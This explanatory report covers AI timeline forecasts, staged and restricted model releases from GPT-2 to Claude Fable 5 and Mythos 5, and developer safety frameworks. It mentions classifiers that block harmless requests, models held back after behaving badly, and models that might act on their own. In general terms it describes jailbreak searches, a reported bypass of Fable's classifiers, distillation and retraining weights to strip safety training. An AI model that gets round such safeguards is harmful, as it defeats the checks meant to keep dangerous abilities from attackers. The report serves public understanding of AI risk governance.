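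Between 2025 and 2026, the Metaculus forecast date for weakly general AI moved later, even though models were improving quickly. In late July 2026 it stood at August 2028, and the date for a harder Metaculus question, which includes assembling a Lego set, stood at October 2032. A forecast date can slip during a period of progress for two ordinary reasons. Someone who always thinks there is an even chance of success within the next two years must move her median a year later for each year that passes without success. The weakly general AI question also requires one system to pass every test on a list, so a much better model doesn't settle it until somebody runs them all.

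The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026 gives much later dates than Metaculus. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the median superforecaster gave 2047. Three conditions come with those years:

- The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks.
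- It must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.
- The years assume that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, which the median respondent thought 80% likely.

The last condition makes the headline year earlier than an ordinary median. Assuming the event happens, the experts gave a 50% chance that it happens before 2050 and a 75% chance that it happens before 2065. If we also count the 20% chance that it doesn't happen by 2100, the median moves to about 2057, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (50% divided by 80%).

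Respondents are also predicting what other panelists will think, which is easy to confuse with predicting the event. In an earlier LEAP survey, experts estimated what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI in 2030. The institute first presented these estimates as probabilities and corrected its report after readers objected.

The panel's short-term and long-term answers don't fit together well. The median expert expected an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and gave even odds that it would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 to eight hours is only 1.2 doublings, so the two answers imply a doubling roughly every three years. METR has never measured a doubling time that long. Some experts may expect progress to stall, but it seems more likely that many answered the second question without working out what their first answer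 implied.

### A forecast from computing power

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to replace such guesses with a calculation. She estimated how much computation the human brain does, and used that to estimate how much it would take to train a system that does as much. She then projected how quickly computation would get cheaper and how much developers would be willing to spend. Her forecast was the date when that spending would buy enough computation. Her median for transformative AI, meaning AI that can do everything as well as people can, was 2052.

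The compute requirement is the least certain number in this calculation and could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. An error that large would move the date by ten years if affordable compute doubles each year, or by about four if it grows fivefold each year, as Epoch AI has estimated for frontier models.

In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040, twelve years earlier than she had predicted two years before. By Alexander's count, only about one and a half of her four reasons came from GPT models being more impressive than she had expected. She had also lowered the bar for what counts as transformative and corrected some of her inputs, including an estimate of the cost of computation that had been too high. Alexander had hoped that an explicit model would be less sensitive to the news than intuition, and was disappointed by such a large revision in so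 short a time. But most of the revision came from correcting the model, and its explicitness at least let readers see which parts she had corrected.

### The AI Futures model

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the summary given by Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially, AI passes the human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. The group's forecasts have since moved in both directions, getting later around the start of 2026. HotNews' *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) cites a Guardian article that puts fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034.

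The AI Futures Project's model first predicts when an Automated Coder will exist. This is an AI system so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one.

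The faster doubling time came from new measurements, but the lower requirement came from a change of mind about the target. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3) without any model improving. By simple extrapolation from the April 2026 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours, the faster doubling time brings the date forward by about 15 months and the lower requirement by another seven, so about a third of this simple revision doesn't come from new data. Kokotajlo's actual model is more complicated because in it AI also speeds up research.

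Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added two other ways of estimating the date. In one, a forecaster guesses how much revenue the leading company will have when it gets an Automated Coder, then uses that figure to estimate the date. Revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

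Their preferred method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift is 2, that this excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that the required uplift is 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives a forecast of May 2028.

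The target is less arbitrary than a time horizon, but the starting value is hard to measure. METR (2026) thinks its own trial of programmers probably underestimated the speed-up from AI, because 30–50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without it. Respondents to a later METR survey (2026) reported a median speed-up of 3 times, but a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. Starting from 3 would bring Kokotajlo's date forward by five months, and starting from 1.2 would delay it by about a year. The respondents also expected their gains to slow, estimating that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and would multiply it by 2.5 in March 2027.

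Kokotajlo's three methods gave nearly the same date, which encouraged him. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, so the agreement partly reflects his own expectations.

### The revision of November 2026

Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic changed the group's forecasts far more than any single AI model had. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the forecasting model, the most aggressive in the group, so large an effect by November had less than a 4% chance. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research had also expected a smaller effect, with a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

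All six authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They define this as roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of reaching it before 2029. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI systems able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

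The forecasters made simple extrapolations of research judgement, self-reported speed-ups and the share of Anthropic's work that Claude automates, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also ran their old forecasting model many times with different settings and kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027. The dates became later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

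The February date deserves the least weight. It is an extreme output of a model that had just made a large error, and Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of that error but reached no firm conclusion. Every date that starts from 1.7 also depends on METR's judgement, and METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall acceleration had been only 1.3 times. The simple extrapolations are easier to defend, but they assume that a trend measured over about a year will continue for another year.

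### How AI 2027 has done so far

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded each numerical prediction in their scenario, *AI 2027*, by dividing the progress that had occurred by the progress predicted for the same period. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reported that progress on these measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that rate, the scenario's final stage, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place within 2027. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

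The grade depends on how one averages. In February, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. A critic quoted by Second Thoughts, a blog on AI progress, pointed out that AI had sped up AI companies' software research and development by only 17% of the predicted amount, and that the overall figure came mainly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The reply was that AI companies' revenue, then at 80% of the prediction, had since exceeded it. Revenue is good evidence that customers find the models useful, but much weaker evidence that the models speed up AI research, which the scenario depends on.

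By November, the evidence on AI's contribution to research looked much more favorable to the scenario. Lifland and colleagues calculate that a 1.7-fold acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The 1.7-fold figure measures the overall pace of progress, not the speed-up of software research and development, and it comes from one company, so it doesn't override the earlier grade. The scenario has been most wrong about public concern over AI, which has risen far less than predicted, but this concern hardly affects how fast the technology improves.

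The scenario's events are also dated earlier than most of its authors' median forecasts, so grading the scenario is different from grading those forecasts. FutureSearch (2025), one of the groups behind its timeline forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did.

### The case for later dates

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that METR's trend said little about AGI and, if anything, counted against the most aggressive forecasts. It pointed out that language models had beaten people on a reading-comprehension benchmark by 2018 while still being useless for most work. The claim about forecasts was reasonable then, because the best model had a time horizon of about an hour and, at one doubling every seven months, would have needed more than six years to reach 2,000 hours.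 That claim is much weaker now that the trend has sped up, but the faster trend doesn't weaken the claim that it says little about AGI.

A long time horizon on one kind of work may be a poor guide to performance on another. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI systems would have a 50% horizon of years or even decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It expected the 90% horizon on the same tasks to be more like hours or days. A model could therefore pass the 2,000-hour mark on such tasks and still be unable to replace an employee, whose work is often hard to check and who has to be right far more than half the time.

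In October 2025, Dwarkesh Patel asked Andrej Karpathy, who expects human-level AI much later than Kokotajlo does, what was holding back coding agents. Karpathy answered, "Actually making it work." Malcolm Murray, one of the writers of the International AI Safety Report, told the Guardian that many people had moved their forecasts later during 2025 as they realised how uneven AI's abilities were. He also expected great inertia in the real world. Inertia is a better reason to expect AI to change society later than to expect a laboratory to have a human-level system later, unless the definition of human-level requires wide use.

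Cost could also separate those two dates. If long reasoning or repeated attempts make a system ten times as expensive as the person it replaces, it doesn't meet LEAP's definition of AGI, no matter how good its work is. Prices for a given level of ability have fallen quickly, so high costs are more likely to delay AGI under that definition than to prevent it permanently.

Slower growth in inputs may also slow progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in the coming years, which would lengthen the doubling time unless AI's own contribution makes up the difference. Developers also can't repeat the rapid early growth of reinforcement learning.

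The most fundamental objection is that language models are the wrong kind of system. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that predicting text will not lead to human-level intelligence because it does not teach a system enough about the physical world. If he is right, scores in coding and mathematics could keep rising without bringing human-level AI any closer. The new theorems of 2026 are strong evidence against the claim that such models can only repeat what people have written, but they are not evidence about physical work. They matter for the narrower question of whether AI can automate AI research, because that research happens almost entirely on computers.

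Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 will soon be testable. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued that it was unlikely to come true. In November 2026, McCandlish conceded that AI still needed people for the most important training work, which suggests that Redwood was right about the date.

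## Who gets a new model first, and in what steps

The developer of a new model has to decide who may use it and how soon. In a staged release, the developer makes the model available in steps. It may publish a smaller version first, keep the weights (the trained parameters) on its own machines, switch off some functions or admit only certain users. It then watches how people use the model before deciding whether to release more.

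How much of a release the developer can undo depends mainly on where the weights are. If the model runs on the developer's own machines, the developer can tighten a filter, ban a user or shut the model down within hours. Once other people have copied the weights, it can do none of this, and anyone with a copy can retrain the model to undo its safety training.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) orders release options by how much outsiders receive. The examples show how each developer first released its model.

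| Level | What outsiders get | Example | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement | Gopher (DeepMind) | Nothing to take back |
| Staged | More at each step | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Only what it hasn't yet let people download |
| Hosted | A website or app that runs the model | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | All access |
| API | A connection for their own software | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | All access |
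| Downloadable | The weights | OPT-175B (Meta) | Nothing |
| Fully open | The weights, training text and code | GPT-J (EleutherAI) | Nothing |

Staged release is hard to place on this scale because it is a way of moving along it. GPT-2, for example, was eventually released as a download. Solaiman treats the choice of users as a separate decision, since a developer can restrict a website, an API or a download to people it has approved.

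### GPT-2 in four steps

In February 2019, OpenAI announced that GPT-2 could write a page or more of coherent text, though it usually took a few tries to get a good sample. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warns that people could use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore published a paper and the smallest version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training text and the training code. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, this was the first known case of a major research group keeping AI work secret on safety grounds.

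OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give everyone else time to discuss the consequences.

| 2019 | Model released for download | What else OpenAI shared |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Paper and code for generating text |
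| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes; the two larger models, for selected partners only |
| August | 774 million | Technical report and a model legal agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million and later corrected them.)

At each step, OpenAI considered how much the next model would add to what people could already do. In May it judged that the 355-million-parameter version was riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the full model, and that many groups could already train a model as good. It also looked for signs of misuse and considered how much human help each version needed to produce convincing text.

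Four universities and institutes studied the larger models before the public could download them. Cornell tested how easily the text fooled people, and the Middlebury Institute examined how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon worked on measuring bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection of generated text. OpenAI reported in August that in one Cornell experiment, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had first picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign would.

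In a later Cornell survey, readers gave text from the 355-million-parameter model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, text from the 774-million model 6.72, and text from the full model 6.91. Most of the gain came with the 774-million model, which was already public, and OpenAI said the small remaining difference made it more inclined to take the final step and release the full model.

The other results were less reassuring. Researchers at Middlebury showed that they could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI estimated that a detector in real use would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. Suppose the detector also flags 5% of human writing, and a machine wrote one in a hundred posts on a website. Out of 10,000 posts, the detector would correctly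 flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so about five in six of the flagged posts would have human authors.

By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, only some discussion of GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing. It admitted that it couldn't know of every threat. The people most likely to misuse the model also had good reason to hide what they were doing, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

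### The critics and the copies

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported, the day after the February announcement, that academic language researchers had reacted mostly badly to it. Many thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it to attract attention. The digital-rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before releasing the research, and that the resulting articles had titles such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse."

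The complaint about publicity is fair, but the claim that GPT-2 was nothing special was wrong. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.6, compared with 99 for the previous record and an estimated 1 to 2 for people. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* described this result as by far the closest any program had come to anticipating long passages of text.

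A more practical objection was that other people could build the model themselves. When OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version in August, it had already spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but none had published a full-size copy. Two master's students at Brown University soon published one. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no experience in language modelling and that training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model, and rebuilt the training text by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. Their model's perplexity was close to GPT-2's on most of the tests they ran.

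Gokaslan and Cohen argued that delaying a release works only if the model is hard to copy, and that researchers needed large models to detect machine-written text. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that people were still downloading Gokaslan and Cohen's training text almost 500,000 times a month.

OpenAI's example influenced other developers. Hugging Face, which distributes AI models, decided not to release a large GPT-2, the makers of Grover held back their largest versions, and AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its own model. But once one group published a full-size model, the public had access to one even though other groups had held back. Holding back probably delayed that access by a few months. MIT Technology Review reports that OpenAI nevertheless considered both the staged release and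 the research partnerships worth repeating.

### From downloads to paid access

In June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 through a paid API to people who applied, rather than releasing progressively larger versions in stages. It kept the weights, so it could review what customers were building and cut off those who misused the model. OpenAI also gave commercial reasons, saying that the API would help pay for research and that few outsiders had the hardware to run a model with 175 billion parameters.

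An API also limits what independent researchers can learn. Solaiman notes that GPT-3's users could at first only send text and read the reply, although outsiders later used EleutherAI's testing software to work out the sizes of the models behind the interface. She found that developers moved towards closed releases after GPT-2. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters mostly stayed near the open end of her scale, while large companies restricted their most powerful models.

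OpenAI did much of GPT-4's staged release before the public launch. The model finished training in August 2022, and the public got access in March 2023. In between, more than 50 outside experts tried to make it produce harmful answers, and OpenAI used their findings to train it further. This avoided exposing the public to an untested model, but the experts could look only for dangers they had thought of.

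In February 2023, Meta tried a middle course. It offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove the copies but could not get them all taken down. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops, and a Stanford team had spent less than $600 training the smallest one to follow instructions.

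Meta limited who could have the model, but everyone it approved received a complete copy that Meta couldn't withdraw. This made a leak likely from the start, because the risk grows with the number of recipients. If each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking the file, sharing it with 20 people carries about a 10% risk of a leak, and sharing it with 1,000 people raises that risk to more than 99%.

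Solaiman had warned that same month that restrictions on downloads were unreliable because researchers share files, although she thought the restrictions still created some barrier. She also described the staged release of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its developer offered it as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but they leaked 12 days later. In July 2023 Meta let almost anyone download LLaMA's successor, even for commercial use.

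### One model under two names

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. They included large technology, cloud, cybersecurity and financial firms, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first. In early June, Anthropic invited another 150 or so organisations in more than 15 countries to join.

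Anthropic had said from the beginning that it hoped to offer these abilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions, for approved organisations. Separate AI systems called classifiers check Fable users' requests. According to Anthropic, requests that look like hacking, and those on most topics in biology and chemistry, go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead, and the user receives a notice. The classifiers do the same with suspected distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers in bulk to train its own. Distillation gives the competitor some of the model's abilities without access to its weights, and the developer can't take them back.

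The split depends on the classifiers, because Fable has all of Mythos's abilities and anyone who gets past the classifiers can use them. GPT-2's staged release didn't have this weakness, since the 124-million-parameter version lacked the full model's abilities. Before Fable's launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that would defeat the safeguards in general, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial.

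### The suspension of Fable 5

Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone that evening, saying this was the only way to be sure of complying.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported that officials had told the company they had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method unlocked Mythos's cyber abilities in only one specific instance and would also work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had not acted against. It argued that no company could launch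 a model if the government recalled every model with a flaw of that size. This argument is persuasive if Anthropic described the flaw correctly, but outsiders could not check the description.

Some observers suspected that the order was politically motivated, because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Others thought the company had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its product was.

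On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls (Willison, 2026). Customers began to get Fable back the next day (*Fable's Return and Fallout*), but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to US organisations that the government had approved. The episode showed that a developer can withdraw a hosted model overnight from every customer, including those who had never asked it about security.

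### Who can use what in late 2026

OpenAI planned to open GPT-6 Astra to paying ChatGPT users and API customers within days of giving it to the first selected organisations. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, which OpenAI reserved for trusted testers because the model had reached the highest cyber risk level in the company's safety framework. OpenAI plans to admit more people and loosen the restrictions through its Daybreak programme. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a test result for "GPT-6 Cyber", which suggests that OpenAI, too, now has a separate version for cybersecurity work.

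OpenAI cannot have learned much about misuse from a head start of a few days. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Astra's protection against misuse therefore comes mostly from the functions OpenAI has withheld.

| Release in 2026 | What the general version won't do itself | Who can get more |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | No general version | About 50 partners, then about 150 more |
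| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Hacking tasks; most biology and chemistry | Glasswing partners; selected biologists to follow |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September | Writing exploits, penetration testing, scanning compiled programs for flaws; research in the life sciences | Vetted US organisations |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Advanced cybersecurity | A small group of trusted testers |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November | Many cybersecurity and biology requests | Organisations that pass Anthropic's vetting |

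Anthropic vets security teams through its Cyber Verification Program and biologists through its Life Sciences Verification Program. The life sciences program was open only by invitation in September, according to R&D World, but by November researchers could apply.

### What the safeguards cost legitimate users

Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to be cautious, accepting that they would catch some harmless requests, and expected them to step in during fewer than 5% of sessions. Even with an average that low, a few people can be affected much more often. If 2% of users were biologists who lost access to Fable in every session, and everyone else lost it in 3% of theirs, the overall rate would still be just under 5%.

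The company has since loosened the restrictions twice. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that improved biology classifiers flag harmless medical and elementary biology questions 85% less often than Fable 5's original ones. Anthropic also says users of its coding tool will get about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity classifiers, partly because it now lets Fable look for flaws in software, though not write programs that exploit them. Mint reports that Anthropic then claimed about 55% fewer unneeded blocks for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, but users can't tell from that percentage alone how often the model still blocks harmless requests.

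Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, the difference between their test scores directly estimates how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, so users lose about one in twelve of the tasks the model could do without the safeguards. The loss looks smaller in scientific computing, where Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%.

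Users whose requests the classifiers flag also get help from an older model than they might expect. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that in most of its applications, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, although Opus 5.5 has been available since September. Users such as security engineers are still better off with an older model's help than with a refusal.

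Customers also lose some privacy. Since June, Anthropic has by default kept all business traffic on these models for 30 days so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests. Banks and hospitals may have promised their own clients that no outside company will store their data. Anthropic has developed a system that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable without having their data retained.

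### Whether the head start is worth it

The best argument for restricting Mythos Preview is that finding a flaw in software takes much less time than getting everyone to install the repair. Glasswing's first partners had about two months before Fable 5 appeared, and they kept their advantage over attackers after that because Fable's classifiers block hacking. The advantage lasts until somebody defeats the classifiers, which developers can only partly prevent, or until attackers get an equally capable model elsewhere, perhaps one they can download. Developers have almost no control over whether that happens.

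Gradual access has also produced useful evidence. Anthropic could narrow its classifiers because it had seen which harmless requests they caught, and Cornell's survey gave OpenAI a reason to release the full GPT-2. Starting with strict limits and relaxing them is safer than the reverse when a mistake could help someone carry out a serious attack. But nobody has published a count of the attacks that the delay prevented, so its value to defenders is a reasonable inference.

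Unequal access is harder to justify. The first Glasswing partners included some of the world's richest companies, which already had large security teams. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software needs the help more but is less likely to be included. Organisations outside the US were at an even greater disadvantage, because Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations at first. Anthropic says it wants to add international partners. Customers without direct access to Mythos can also get some of the benefit through Anthropic's Claude Security product, which uses the model to scan their code.

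Since 2019, people have suspected that calling a model "too dangerous to release" is a sales pitch. Developers do lose some sales by restricting access, which is evidence against this, but they lose less when computing power is short. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it could not predict demand, so it planned to include the model in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge subscribers extra until it had enough capacity. A company in that position has commercial reasons to start with a few large customers, even if its safety concerns are sincere.

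*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford researchers, proposed that a neutral board should choose who gets early access. Outside testers could then publish unflattering results without worrying that the developer would exclude them from the next round. In 2026 Anthropic widened access to Mythos in consultation with the US government. The government is independent of Anthropic but hardly neutral, since in February it had ordered its agencies to stop using the company's models.

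## How capability tests lead to safeguards, delays and pauses

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity abilities under its safety framework, a set of published rules that it had written before the model existed. Such a framework states which dangerous abilities a developer will test for and which safeguards each level of ability requires. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework came out that December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed in May 2024.

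These frameworks were mainly plans for models that might be too capable to release safely. OpenAI and Anthropic held back models and training runs in 2026, but mostly because a model behaved badly or their own security wasn't yet good enough.

### From a named danger to a decision

A developer that follows a safety framework goes through roughly these steps:

1. It names an ability that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into well-protected computer systems.
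2. It sets a capability threshold, the level of that ability at which its ordinary safeguards would no longer be enough.
3. It tests new models, usually with their safeguards switched off, to see how close they come.
4. It decides whether the results rule out that the model has reached the threshold.
5. If they don't, it adds safeguards and checks whether these reduce the risk enough.
6. It releases the model, releases a restricted version or holds the model back.

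OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for each danger, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* explains that a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity can find unknown flaws across well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Such a model could do serious damage before its release if someone stole it or it acted on its own.

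Step 4 is the hardest because testers learn more from a model's success than from its failure. Breaking into a test network shows that a model has the ability to do so, but when a model fails, it may lack the ability or the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time.

Anthropic faced this problem in February 2025, shortly before it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on a Bloomberg article, reports that safety staff warned Dario Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL). An ASL-2 model could give instructions for such weapons, but not reliably, and in no more detail than a web search. An ASL-3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge to make or use one. If a model reached ASL-3 before stronger safeguards were ready, Anthropic would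 have to weaken it or postpone its release.

Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion, and rivals were launching models, but he gave the team time for more tests. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. The framework did delay a launch at an awkward time, but the delay was short, and the test results were what the company would have wanted.

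### Forecasting inside the frameworks

A developer that tests only finished models may find that it has already built one it can't protect. The early frameworks therefore required tests during training, at intervals based on effective compute. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so a method that halves the compute needed to reach a given loss doubles effective compute.

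Anthropic's 2023 policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months regardless. OpenAI's first framework (2023) set the interval at a twofold increase and listed forecasting as one of its purposes. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase.

These intervals may last only months. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months, effective compute grows about 14-fold a year. It then doubles in about three months, quadruples in about six and grows sixfold in about eight.

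Anthropic also wanted a margin for gains between tests. It aimed to set its warning level so that a model would trigger it with a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger began. If a model fell just short of the warning level, it would next be tested when its effective compute had grown fourfold. The danger would then begin at 1.5 times the model's new effective compute. At 14-fold growth a year, the developer would reach that point in less than two months, and would have to get its safeguards ready in that time or stop training.

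This margin depends on a forecast of how an ability grows with compute, but some abilities stay near zero and then rise steeply. Effective compute is also based on loss, so it misses much of what a model gains after pretraining. Anthropic's 2024 revision therefore added a second trigger, six months' worth of improvements from later training and better ways of using the model. OpenAI changed its approach for a similar reason. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* notes that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed tests it could run more frequently.

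Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its real ones, so an alert also serves as a forecast about the next model. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity, which meant a revised version might reach the real threshold within months.

### How the three texts compare

The table compares the OpenAI text of April 2025, the Anthropic text of February 2026 and the Google DeepMind text of September 2025.

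| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI that improves AI | Chemical and biological weapons; automated AI research | Misuse in biology, cybersecurity and manipulation; automated AI research; loss of human control |
| Name for the levels | High and Critical | Capability thresholds | Critical Capability Levels |
| What the developer must do | Have safeguards before release at High, and also during development at Critical | Publish regular risk reports and a plan for improving safety | Review a written argument that the risk is acceptable before release |
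| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership | Anthropic's leadership | Google's internal governance bodies |

OpenAI's text comes closest to a fixed rule, although somebody still has to decide when safeguards reduce a risk "sufficiently". Anthropic used to have a stricter rule, but partly because of competition, its February 2026 revision dropped a promise to pause development if adequate safeguards weren't ready. The company now makes a case-by-case argument about whether its safeguards are good enough. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic concluded in an August 2026 report that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described in the report.

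The same month, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework. Axios reports that most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it described were still theoretical. The rewrite was reasonable, but it came just as one of OpenAI's models was approaching the framework's highest level.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon. It had ruled this out for every earlier model, and it had not established that Opus 4 could give such help. OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

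Both companies were right to act before they had proof. The safeguards were mostly filters and tighter security, and a mistake about biological weapons would do far more harm than those measures. But a precautionary rating is weaker evidence about a model than it appears. Someone who reads that a model is rated "High" may take this as a measurement of what the model can do, when the developer may only have run out of tests that the model fails.

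Anthropic's later policy sets one threshold, CB-1, for significant help with known chemical and biological weapons, and another, CB-2, for novel weapons that could do far more damage. The company treats its recent models as having reached CB-1. In its June 2026 system card, the safety report for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2. It also warned there that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so the judgement depends heavily on what counts as novel. Nobody should test this directly, because that would require someone to design a new weapon with the model's help.

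### From High to Critical in seven months

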